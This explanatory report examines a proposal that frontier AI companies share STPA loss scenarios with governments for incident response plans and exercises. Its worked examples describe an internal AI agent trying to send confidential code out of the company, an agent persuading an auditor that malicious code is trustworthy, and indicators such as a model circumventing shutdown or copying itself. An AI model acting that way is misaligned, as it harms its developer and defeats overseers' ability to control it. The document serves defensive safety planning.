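# Sharing AI Companies' Loss Scenarios with Government for Incident Response Plans and Tabletop Exercises

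## The proposal and the terms needed to follow it

A loss scenario is a written account of how the controls on a system could fail and lead to harm. Engineers in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries write them as part of hazard analysis, preferably early enough for designers to close the gaps. In 2025 Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested that frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, could give their loss scenarios to government bodies. Officials could then use them to write incident response plans, which set out in advance who does what when something goes wrong, and to design exercises for rehearsing a response.

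### Where the proposal comes from

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) is about whether AI companies should adopt STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method for finding how the control of a system, by people, software or organisations, could become unsafe. The method's fourth and last stage produces loss scenarios. Nearly all of the paper concerns what STPA could do for the companies' own safety work. The proposal is a single sentence in Section 4.6, where the paper discusses preparedness for serious incidents. Mylius writes that if companies shared details of their loss scenarios with government bodies, the scenarios could help in developing response plans and serve as inputs to tabletop exercises and simulations.

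Mylius does not say which government body should receive the scenarios, how much detail a company should hand over, who would turn a scenario into a plan, or how to tell whether the scenario improved the plan. The paper does recommend a seven-step pilot study, but the pilot takes place inside a company and involves no officials. One or two staff build the analysis, compare its findings with those of the company's current techniques, and track the cost. Mylius also suggests that developers share analyses through an industry body to make the method cheaper to adopt.

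None of this is a fault, because the paper is about something else, but the rest of the paper gives the proposal little support. Its worked example shows that STPA can find causes of failure that a looser analysis might miss. Mylius did not test whether an emergency planner could use those causes.

Mylius expects STPA to help with preparedness particularly where the analysis is broad, covering a company's senior leadership, regulators, incident reporting hubs, and the providers of computing power and network infrastructure. The worked example is much narrower. It concerns an AI agent that a company uses for its own research and that might try to send confidential code outside the company. The system's boundary is the company itself, and all six listed losses (of intellectual property, reputation, money and so on) are the company's. Mylius notes that a full analysis could add losses to other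 parties, such as damage to national security.

### The claim that governments were underprepared

Mylius raised the subject because of a warning from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on extreme risks. In a 2025 paper, Tommy Shaffer Shane and Robinson suggested that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years, a period ending in 2028.

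CLTR made a fuller case in September 2025, this time for the United Kingdom. Shaffer Shane told TIME that officials might pull levers in a crisis and find "that they're not really attached to anything". The think tank wanted Britain's planned AI bill to let the government compel companies to share information and, in an emergency, to restrict access to their models. It also wanted officials to hold regular preparedness exercises. Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, says CLTR called for government access to information about threats from frontier AI, partly for scenario planning, and for regular tests of the national response in which leading AI companies take part. Together those two requests come close to what Mylius proposed, except that CLTR wanted them backed by law and Mylius wrote only of companies sharing information.

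Others reached similar conclusions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addressed the same weakness for incidents in which an AI system acts outside human control. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to draw up contingency plans for AI risk scenarios. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI policy, wrote in a heading that response capacity "exists on paper only". These organisations work on preparedness and could be expected to find it inadequate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

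The US administration's AI Action Plan gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the job of bringing AI into incident response standards and practices. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST was still looking for gaps in existing US guidance. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether that guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from those it already covered.

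The claim that governments are underprepared is less obviously true of China. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a technical guide to emergency response for generative AI services that followed in September. Including these incidents in a plan may not mean that China is able to respond to them. Underprepared governments range from those with no plan to those with a plan that nobody has tested.

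### Stages of a response, and how people rehearse them

Incident response has a standard vocabulary, most of it from cybersecurity. A 2012 US guide set out four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The current guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which NIST finalised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). It treats preparation as part of an organisation's wider risk management rather than as a phase of the incident cycle. Each incident then runs through detection, response and recovery, and the lessons feed back into everything else. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* uses nearly the same divisions.

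Mylius's research agent illustrates the stages. Preparing means deciding in advance who may order the agent's shutdown and who needs to be called. Detecting means noticing that the agent has tried to send code out and confirming that the alarm is real. Responding means stopping the agent and finding out what has left the company's systems. Recovering means restoring the research service once it is safe. Reporting means formally notifying an authority. It has no stage of its own in the NIST cycle, and a company may have to do it while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage.

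In one of Mylius's loss scenarios, the failure occurs at the response stage. The security team sees the attempt but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. An incident response plan could settle in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown, which is roughly the kind of help the proposal is meant to provide.

It is unclear how well the cyber vocabulary fits AI. In an abstract for the May workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that each of the four older phases needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* makes the stronger objection that a cyber response plan would call in the wrong people if an AI system coached someone through making a biological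 weapon, since nobody would have broken into a computer.

Raunak and Cihon deal with this by dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. They proposed separate work on each. Mylius's agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. Confidential data leaves the company, as in a cyberattack, but the company's own system takes it. A government would have to decide who should handle such an incident, and it would be better to decide before one happens.

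Organisations find such gaps by holding exercises. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident meet, a facilitator presents a fictional one, and they talk through what they would do. IADC Lexicon's *Tabletop Exercise*, adapting US federal exercise doctrine, defines the purpose as validating the plans, procedures and agreements for managing an incident. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise*, quoting an older NIST guide, notes that facilitators often introduce new developments during the exercise.

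A simulation goes further, in that participants' decisions change what happens next or participants operate real procedures or systems. These practices are routine for ordinary cyber incidents. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* requires public bodies to exercise their cyber response plans at least once a year, using documented scenarios that together cover the whole response cycle.

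### Sharing, reporting and responding

Sharing a loss scenario with a government is different from reporting an incident, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) states the distinction most clearly. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The brief compares information sharing, incident reporting and incident response on four points.

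| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties, each giving and receiving | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware of incidents and able to oversee safety | Containing the harm and putting it right |
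| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the parties affected |

Handing over a loss scenario is information sharing rather than incident reporting, because nothing has happened yet. In Mylius's glossary, an incident is an event that results in a loss, and a near-miss is an event that could have resulted in one under other conditions. A loss scenario describes causes that could produce such an event, which may never happen. The Frontier Model Forum would leave many near-misses and warning signs to voluntary channels even though they did happen, so the case for treating scenarios as incident reports is weaker still. One of the Forum's examples of information sharing is close to Mylius's proposal. In it, a developer briefs a government agency on an emerging threat model, or on early findings from its attempts to make its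 own systems fail.

A law on incident reporting will therefore not by itself get companies to share loss scenarios, however strictly officials enforce it. Sharing usually depends on goodwill, and the Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage. Sharing also normally runs in both directions, but Mylius describes only what companies would share. The proposal does not say whether officials would share anything in return, such as the finished plan or an account of what an exercise revealed.

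Sharing need not be voluntary. Under CLTR's proposal, a government could demand threat information before any incident. That would still be sharing in its timing and purpose, even if the one-way flow looked more like reporting. The distinction can also be unclear when a company's staff write a loss scenario because of something odd they saw last week, since the document may then partly describe a real event. The Forum advises against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties, arguing that companies would respond by sharing less. The Forum has an interest in this advice because its members are the companies those duties would bind, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

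The benefit Mylius has in mind would come later, during the response to an incident. The sharing agreement among the Forum's members already permits the use of shared information to strengthen incident response plans. But the Forum also cautions that having a mechanism for receiving reports does not give a body the capacity to act on them, and The Future Society likewise writes that "reporting is not response". The same is true of loss scenarios, which would help a ministry respond only if somebody builds a plan or an exercise from them.

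### Four premises

Mylius states the conclusion without setting out the steps. For the proposal to be a good one, four things have to be true:

1. Companies have loss scenarios, or could produce them, that governments lack.
2. Officials can turn those scenarios into response plans and exercises.
3. Plans and exercises built on the scenarios work better than those built without them.
4. Companies and governments can arrange the sharing at an acceptable cost.

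The words "or could produce them" matter because companies may hold few loss scenarios in the strict sense. Mylius examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but no systematic way of identifying hazards. A government that asked for loss scenarios might therefore be asking for new work. The claim that governments lack the underlying knowledge is more plausible. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

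Mylius's example is narrow, which makes it hard to turn a scenario into a government response plan. An account of why a security team hesitated is useful to the company that employs the team, but a ministry needs to know what it would see from outside, whom it could call and what it could order them to do. An analysis limited to the company contains little of that. The broader analysis that Mylius recommends might supply it, but would take more work and involve more parties.

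The third premise, the only one the paper does not address, is that real scenarios from companies prepare officials better than invented ones. Exercise designers can invent a storyline without a company's help, and officials still get practice from working through it. Real scenarios have to add something to that, such as a failure nobody else would have thought of or a detail that exposes a gap in the plan. The natural test would be to give similar teams the two kinds of material and compare how well they handle an incident that is new to both.

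Sharing loss scenarios has drawbacks for both companies and government. A company would be handing over a frank account of how its safeguards could fail, which a competitor, litigant or attacker would like to read. The government has to protect the document and find people who can understand it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that sharing without a clear purpose burdens recipients with information that lacks context and is irrelevant to their decisions. Some of these drawbacks depend on how much a company discloses, and Mylius's phrase "details of loss scenarios" could mean anything from a paragraph to the full analysis.

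## What a loss scenario is and how hazard analysis produces one

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss scenario more exactly, as a description of the causal factors that can lead to unsafe control actions and to hazards. This definition is hard to understand without the three STPA steps that come before it.

Analysts using older hazard analysis methods mostly divide a system into components and ask how each could fail. Leveson and Thomas describe accidents in which no component failed, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander had sensitive sensors on its legs so that the software could cut the descent engines at touchdown. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. The software requirements didn't account for this, so the software shut the engines down while the craft was still 40 metres up. The sensors and the software both worked as designed. STPA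 therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts examine who or what can give which commands, on what information, and how those commands could be wrong.

### The four steps and one scenario

In the first step, analysts and stakeholders agree on the losses they want to prevent and then on the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard must be something the system's designers can influence. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, even though the wind may determine whether anyone dies.

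The research agent in Mylius's example can read and write internal code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The loss is L1, unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and the hazard is H1, the agent transmitting sensitive data to outsiders. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint that the agent must not transmit such data. Mylius departs from the handbook by listing 18 hazards, when Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten, and by naming one component (the agent) in H1, when a hazard should describe the whole system. "Sensitive data leaves the company" would be closer to their rules and would also cover a leak by an employee.

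The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Each controller, whether a person, a team or a program, has a way of making decisions and a set of beliefs about what it controls. STPA calls these beliefs a process model. An arrow in the diagram means that someone can send a command, but the recipient may not obey it. In Mylius's diagram, the controllers include the Blue Team, the developers who run the safeguards around the agent. One of their commands is to shut down the deployment.

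In the third step the analysts take each command and look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen:

| Way of being unsafe | Automatic aircraft brakes (Leveson and Thomas) | Shutdown of the research agent (Mylius) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No braking during the landing roll | No shutdown when the agent leaks data |
| Present but harmful | Braking during a normal take-off | Shutdown when there has been no leak |
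| Wrong time or order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Shutdown comes late after an attempted leak |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed enough | Shutdown goes on after the team has dealt with the leak |

Each entry must include the circumstances, because an action that is normally safe can be unsafe in some situations. Braking an aircraft, for example, becomes unsafe only during take-off. Mylius pursues the late shutdown, labelled UCA7.3, which could contribute to twelve of the 18 hazards, including H1. Analysts don't yet ask why the team would delay, or whether another safeguard would prevent the loss.

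The fourth step is to ask why a controller might give a bad command or withhold a good one. It may have broken down, its way of deciding may be flawed, another controller may have passed it an unsafe instruction, or its beliefs about the situation may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas also call for scenarios in which the command is right but has no effect, as when brakes engage on a wet runway and the aircraft keeps sliding.

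Mylius's answer for the late shutdown is scenario LS7.3.1, in which competitive or economic pressure to finish high-priority research holds the Blue Team back. It has four causal factors:

- The company's wish for rapid research conflicts with its security protocol.
- The Blue Team wrongly believes that it can safely let the agent finish the task under closer monitoring.
- Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist.
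- Decision-makers underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the cost of a delay.

As a result, the agent keeps running, the attempt succeeds, and the company loses its intellectual property. Staff also learn that business priorities can override a security protocol.

In this scenario, the monitoring works and the shutdown command is available, so an engineer who tested each component separately would find nothing wrong. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is to list single causes, such as "loss of power", without explaining how they interact. LS7.3.1 avoids this by combining its factors. But they would probably consider it unfinished, because they expect an analyst to explain where a controller's false belief comes from, and Mylius doesn't say why the Blue Team thinks closer monitoring is enough.

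### Documents that resemble loss scenarios

AI companies write, or could write, several other documents that partly overlap with loss scenarios. A government that asked for loss scenarios might easily receive one of these instead.

A threat model describes who or what might cause harm and by what route. In Mylius's example, the threat model is that the agent may try to send code out of the company, and this is an input to the hazard analysis. The loss scenario adds which of the company's own controls would fail, and why. The two can overlap in security work. Leveson and Thomas describe an attacker who fakes an aircraft's wheel-speed signal, so the brake controller treats the plane as still in the air and doesn't brake. This example includes an adversary and a route, as a threat model does, but it is also a loss scenario because it explains a particular unsafe control action. Without that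 explanation, a statement that an attacker could tamper with the sensors would be only a threat model.

Capability thresholds are levels of model ability at which a company has promised to add protections, whereas a loss scenario concerns the controls around the model. LS7.3.1 would be much the same for a stronger or weaker agent, provided the agent could attempt a leak. This distinction is harder to apply when a command, such as releasing a model with light security, is unsafe only above a certain level of ability. The threshold is then part of the unsafe control action, and the loss scenario has to explain how the company could release the model anyway, perhaps because its tests understated what the model could do. Mylius expects some analyses to show companies where they need a threshold.

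Loss scenarios overlap more with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Mylius sketches how to build one from STPA. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy. Below it are claims that the company prevents each loss, then each hazard, and so on down to the individual loss scenarios, where the company gives evidence of its mitigations. At that level the two documents have nearly the same content. For example, the claim that "security staff can order a shutdown over the objections of research leaders" is the reverse of LS7.3.1. A safety case requires evidence that this claim is true, whereas writing the loss scenario only requires showing that the failure could happen. A government that received only the safety case would mostly read about failures the company believes it has dealt with.

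An outage at Google in 2021 shows that the distinction between a loss scenario and an incident report is not always clear. Google had a program that cut a service's share of computing resources if the service seemed not to be using them. The program received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a share far below what the service needed. The cut was delayed by several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received notice of it. It then took effect and caused a significant outage. In December 2024, Google's reliability engineers described the episode as an unsafe control action caused by bad feedback, which is the form of a loss scenario. During the weeks before the outage, a description of the pending cut would have been a loss scenario because no loss had occurred, but it would also have described a real fault that was already leading to one.

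The last document is an exercise scenario, the storyline that participants in an exercise respond to. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe a wargame they ran at Carnegie Mellon University, in which the same text served as both a loss scenario and an exercise scenario. A blue team had to protect a swarm of AI-controlled surveillance drones guarding a military base, using a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks. A red team designed the attacks. In one, the attackers create ambiguous signals, a drone leaves its route to investigate, and the real intruder goes unnoticed. This is a loss scenario because it explains why the drone would fail to raise an alarm, and it was also a move in the game. A tabletop exercise would still need a sequence of events. It would also have to hide the cause, which a loss scenario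 states at the start, because people responding to an incident usually have to work it out.

### How good the evidence for STPA is

To show that STPA takes little staff time, Mylius cites a pilot at Google that Falzone and Thomas reported in 2021. Two engineers worked part-time for five months looking for weaknesses in the reliability of Google's services. They concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the outset.

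This is encouraging but weak evidence. The incidents had already happened, and it is easier to see that an analysis covers a failure once the failure is known. Mylius mentions no second team that analyzed the same services with another method. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Mylius quotes the result twice, once with the phrase "4 other major incidents", which may mean that the engineers had started from an incident they knew about.

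Google's continued use of STPA is more persuasive. It first used the method in 2020, according to slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers. By December 2024, Google had applied it to some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios, and engineers had fixed problems before they led to outages. Each analysis took engineer-weeks. In 2026, two Google engineers were still teaching the method at USENIX's *STPA for Software Workshop*. Google has kept using STPA for several years despite having plenty of alternatives, so its engineers presumably find it useful. Google has not said how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage, or how often the systems it analysed later failed in ways the analysis had missed.

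Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found more causes than older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, in every evaluation that compared them. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident through combinations of failures. They report that STPA found all the causes the older technique found as well as many others, and cost much less. In some evaluations, they write, there had been a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. Keeping the analysts unaware of the accident is a good design because it removes hindsight. But the handbook gives no numbers for these results and cites only presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. The claim needs independent confirmation because it allows no exceptions and comes from the people who developed the method.

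INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, published slides in 2018 that support a more modest claim, that the methods suit different kinds of problem. Both find dangerous failures. Failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through components one by one, also finds failures that make a system unreliable but not dangerous, while STPA also finds dangers that involve no failure. LS7.3.1 involves no failure, so the choice of method plausibly matters for scenarios like it.

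#### Applications to AI

People have applied STPA to AI systems, but there is less evidence on whether it gives better results than other methods. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses three systems: a Dutch one to warn of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one to set insulin doses, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image tools, the team held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team found, mainly by reflecting on their own experience of the analyses, that STPA's steps carried over but needed adapting to opaque models, autonomous behaviour and complex outputs. They also point out that people agree an aircraft shouldn't crash but disagree about many of the harms AI might do, which makes the first step harder. That disagreement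 is probably smaller for the incidents governments worry about most, such as a leak of dangerous capabilities.

A more practical difficulty is the amount of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) counts 320 loss scenarios for a small system of five components and 20 control actions. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 80 possible unsafe control actions, and each of those has four scenarios. A frontier company's real control structure would be much larger. Thomas (2025), who has proposed a more formal procedure for the fourth step, writes in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that beginners also tend to get stuck there.

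One way to reduce the work is to do a less exhaustive analysis. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a company's generative-AI training programme for staff. The analysis took two facilitators and the programme's owner about 50 hours in total over four months, and they rated the result as accurate but not exhaustive. However, a frontier model is much harder to analyse than a staff training programme.

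The other way is to give the repetitive parts to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at going through the checklist of ways a command can be unsafe. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

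The quality depended heavily on the model. When the researchers had the tool analyse its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 principles meant to govern its analyses, while a weaker pair recovered 12. Tetteh and colleagues warn that, without guardrails, such tools cite safety standards that don't exist and write constraints too vague to test. Their tool also doesn't write the loss scenarios that a government would receive under Mylius's proposal, because it goes straight from unsafe control actions to safety constraints.

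*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in how AI agents use tools, and then turning the resulting safety requirements into rules that software can enforce, for example on where data may flow. Such a rule might stop Mylius's research agent from sending code out. It would not stop a manager from delaying a shutdown, so people would still have to deal with the organisational scenarios.

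### Objections to the method

#### No probabilities

STPA is qualitative. Its four steps can show that a delayed shutdown could lead to a leak, but they don't estimate how often leaks would happen.

Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out probabilities because failure rates make sense for parts that wear out at random, but not for software or people. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. They add that engineers on real projects often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even when there are realistic ways for them to occur. Mylius makes a similar argument for frontier AI, where there is little data and an unprecedented event may matter most.

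Leaving out likelihoods works well for a company designing safeguards, because it shouldn't ignore a plausible failure just because somebody guessed it was unlikely, and many fixes are cheap. It works less well for a government. Officials who receive 320 scenarios can't plan for all of them and would like to know which to take first. With STPA, they can trace each scenario to a loss and rank it by how bad that loss would be. To choose between two scenarios that lead to the same loss, they would need likelihoods from another source, such as expert forecasts or records of past incidents.

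Under this method, analysts also record an unsafe control action when a safeguard against it already exists, because the safeguard might not work. A reader who doesn't know this could take a list of loss scenarios as an admission of weakness, when it may only show that the analysts were thorough.

#### The system boundary

Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", so two competent teams could draw the boundary differently and produce different scenarios from the same facts. They advise including whatever the system's designers have some control over. By that rule, Mylius was right to draw the boundary around the company, since the example is about the company's safeguards.

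Under the same rule, a ministry would draw a different boundary, one that includes its own powers. STPA can handle that, and the handbook's example control structure for a regulated industry includes regulators as well as firms. So the objection is no reason to reject the method, but it does mean that a company's ready-made scenarios will rarely describe how the government itself could fail, because the company's diagram includes no officials. To cover those failures, somebody would have to repeat the last three steps with officials included.

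#### Completeness

Leveson and Thomas write that the four ways a control action can be unsafe are "provably complete". People who promote the method sometimes claim more, as in the SREcon slides, which describe its output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss.

The first claim, which is much narrower than the second, is that once a command is in the diagram, any way for it to be unsafe will fall into one of four categories. This doesn't guarantee that the command is in the diagram, that the analysts will think of every circumstance in which it is dangerous, or that they will find every reason for it to go wrong. Drawing a good diagram takes skill. Google found it very difficult to teach in a two-day workshop, especially how much detail to include.

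The drone wargame tested this. The red team devised 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The blue team, using its version of STPA, had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Ten were at least partly successful. The blue team had also missed a hazard that the red team listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks, and it did let the blue team foresee ten. Because the red team also used a modified form of STPA, the game can't show whether another method would have done better. But the results do show that a second group, with less knowledge of the system and a different aim, can find many things the first group missed.

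One small wargame is too little evidence for a general estimate, but its result is evidence against any claim that STPA finds everything. Mylius is careful on this point and recommends the method for checking and extending what companies already do. A government should likewise treat a set of loss scenarios as a partial list of possible failures, and expect that some incidents won't be on it.

### Whether frontier AI companies write loss scenarios

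In the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards. The paper recommends that companies name their method in these frameworks so that outsiders can judge it.

That finding dates from September 2025 and may be out of date for one or more of the four. It also covers only what companies publish. A company could do a careful hazard analysis internally without publishing it, and the workshops and expert discussions that the frameworks mention must produce some accounts of how things could go wrong, even if nobody calls them loss scenarios. But none of the 2025 and 2026 applications of STPA to AI described above is a frontier company's analysis of the controls around its own most capable models, so they give no sign of a change.

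Google comes closest, since it belongs to the same corporate group as Google DeepMind and its reliability engineers have years of experience with STPA. Their December 2024 list of current work included cloud systems, internal networks and several products, but no frontier models. Mylius expects companies to object that they lack the expertise, but that would be a poor excuse for Google.

Most companies would therefore probably have to write loss scenarios from scratch, though this need not take much work if a government asks for only a few. Staff running the pilot Mylius suggests would need a few weeks to learn the method if they already worked in system safety. Judging by Google's experience, each analysis would then take weeks of an engineer's time. Analyses of frontier AI may well take longer, because developers can't specify a frontier model's behaviour as Google's engineers could for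 the software they analysed.

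## How a loss scenario could become part of a government response plan

Mylius doesn't explain how officials would turn a loss scenario into a response plan. The closest the paper comes is a table linking parts of the hazard analysis to a company's own safety work, where Mylius notes that an unsafe control action may show that an emergency procedure is needed and may reveal missing feedback that monitoring could supply. A government planner could extend this idea to five parts of the analysis: the causal factors, the unsafe control action, the controllers, the consequences and the missing feedback.

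### Turning the parts of a scenario into parts of a plan

In the response plan, the scenario's causal factors become warning signs. In LS7.3.1, the scenario in which pressure to finish research delays the shutdown of a leaking agent, all four factors concern what people inside the company want, believe or have the authority to do. Officials can't observe these directly, so the planner has to work out what an official on the phone with the company would hear if each factor were present. A security team that wrongly trusts closer monitoring will report that it has increased monitoring, when the official expected to hear that the agent was off. A team without the authority to shut the agent down will say that it is waiting to hear from research managers.

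Warning systems based on a model's behaviour would miss these signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, with indicators such as a model circumventing a shutdown mechanism to finish its task. At Level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. People could argue over whether an agent used only inside a company counts as research or production. Indicators like these would detect the agent's attempt to send code out, but not the company's hesitation, which allows the attempt to succeed.

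In a response plan, the unsafe control action becomes a decision with a named owner and a deadline. In UCA7.3, the Blue Team, which runs the safeguards, shuts the agent down too late. Mylius's analysis works without defining "too late", but a plan needs a specific time limit. The right limit depends on how quickly the agent could send out a useful amount of code. The company's engineers could estimate that, but a ministry probably couldn't, so the planner would have to ask the company.

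The planner can also use the other ways a shutdown can be unsafe. The team might shut the agent down when nothing has leaked, so the plan needs a quick check that the alarm is real. The plan also needs a condition for restarting the agent, so that the shutdown doesn't last too long, and a fallback in case the team never acts.

The planner turns the scenario's controllers into a contact list. Mylius lists 14 entities, but only four are clearly people or teams, and one of those, the red team, works only before deployment. That leaves the developer using the agent, the Blue Team and an auditor who inspects suspicious output. An official would probably most need to reach the research leaders whose resistance helps cause the delay, but they aren't on Mylius's list, so the planner also has to look for contacts in the causal factors.

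The consequences only partly determine the severity. How much the leak in LS7.3.1 matters to a government depends on what the code does and who now has it. Code for training models more efficiently could matter a great deal if a hostile state obtained it, but much less if it reached a server that nobody was watching. The planner therefore needs a second severity scale, based on losses to the public.

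Finally, if a scenario identifies missing feedback, the response plan can list it as information for officials to request. Mylius lists no missing feedback for LS7.3.1, but does for other scenarios. In LS11.1.1, a program is supposed to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nothing checks that the wipe worked. An official dealing with such an incident should ask for proof that the memory is empty, because the company's assurance that it sent the command is little evidence that the wipe worked. In LS17.2.1, the agent persuades the auditor that malicious code is trustworthy, and nobody checks the auditor's decision, so the official should ask who else has looked at the code. These questions may be the most useful thing a government could get from a loss scenario, since an outsider would have little reason to think of them.

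A plan also needs a trigger. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) suggests one that would work well with hazard analysis. An AI provider would write a "national security case" before deploying a system, and any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. The provider would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. For example, if a company had claimed that its security staff could stop the agent at any time, and research leaders then overruled those staff, that would be an incident even if no code had left the company.

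### A plan entry built from LS7.3.1

The following entry is constructed for illustration. The national AI agency is fictional, and so are the time limits.

| Field | Plan entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | A developer's internal AI agent has tried to send confidential code out of the company and is still running | Hazard H1 and UCA7.3 |
| Warning signs | The company offers closer monitoring instead of a shutdown; security staff are waiting for research managers; the company wants to finish a task first | Causal factors |
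| Check | A second engineer confirms the alarm within 10 minutes; if nobody can, treat it as real | Risk of a needless shutdown (UCA7.2); time limit added |
| Company's decision | The head of security shuts the agent down within 15 minutes of the alarm, without needing research managers' consent | UCA7.3 and the lack of authority; time limit added |
| Government's decision | If the agent is still running 30 minutes after the agency hears of the incident, its duty officer asks the chief executive for a shutdown; after 60 minutes, the minister decides whether to order one | Added |
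| Contacts | Blue Team, head of security, head of research, chief executive, cloud provider, national cyber agency | Blue Team from the list of controllers; research leaders from the causal factors; others added |
| Severity | Low: safeguards blocked the attempt. Medium: code left the company. High: the code could help a hostile state or a criminal group | Consequences; high level added |
| Information to request | Time of the first alarm; what the agent could read; all outgoing traffic since; who kept the agent running, and why | Partly the causal factors; rest added |
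| Restart | The company shows that it has found and closed the route the agent used | Risk of an overlong shutdown (UCA7.4); condition added |
| Public statement | The agency's press office issues it after checking the facts with the company | Added |

The most valuable line is probably the one that lets the head of security act without research managers' consent. It comes directly from a causal factor in the loss scenario, and a planner who knew only that the company had a shutdown procedure would have had no reason to include it. But the company has to adopt this rule beforehand, through an agreement or because a law requires it, since a government can't put it into effect just by writing it into a plan.

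The government's own lines are weaker because they depend on somebody calling the agency. In LS7.3.1 the company believes it has the situation under control, so it has little reason to call. Even a company that met the 24-hour limit in the proposed incident regime could report the attempt long after the code had gone. Officials in this scenario would therefore probably do more good by tracing the code and warning others than by ordering a shutdown.

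Governments might hear sooner from an employee. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, recommend that governments set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers at AI developers. A Blue Team member whom research leaders had overruled might use such a channel if the plan included a phone number that someone would answer, even at night.

### Extending the analysis beyond the company

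About half of the entry had to come from outside Mylius's example because its control structure includes no officials. Suppose an analyst adds a ministry that can order a company to suspend an agent. The ministry could fail to give the order, give it unnecessarily, give it too late, or keep it in force for too long. A loss scenario for the late order might be that the company reports that it is monitoring the agent more closely, the duty officer concludes that the danger has passed, and the ministry's lawyers can't agree on which legal power applies. This scenario is also invented, but it describes a government failure that officials could prevent by training duty officers to ask whether the agent is off and by settling the legal question before an incident.

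Mylius also recommends including providers of computing power and network infrastructure, since they may be able to affect the outcome. A cloud provider could suspend the account on which an agent runs, and a network operator could block traffic to the server receiving the code. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) suggests that computing providers watch for signs of an AI system copying itself and cut off its access to hardware if it does. If the developer owns its data centre, there may be no cloud provider to call about the agent's account, but one could still be hosting the server that receives the code.

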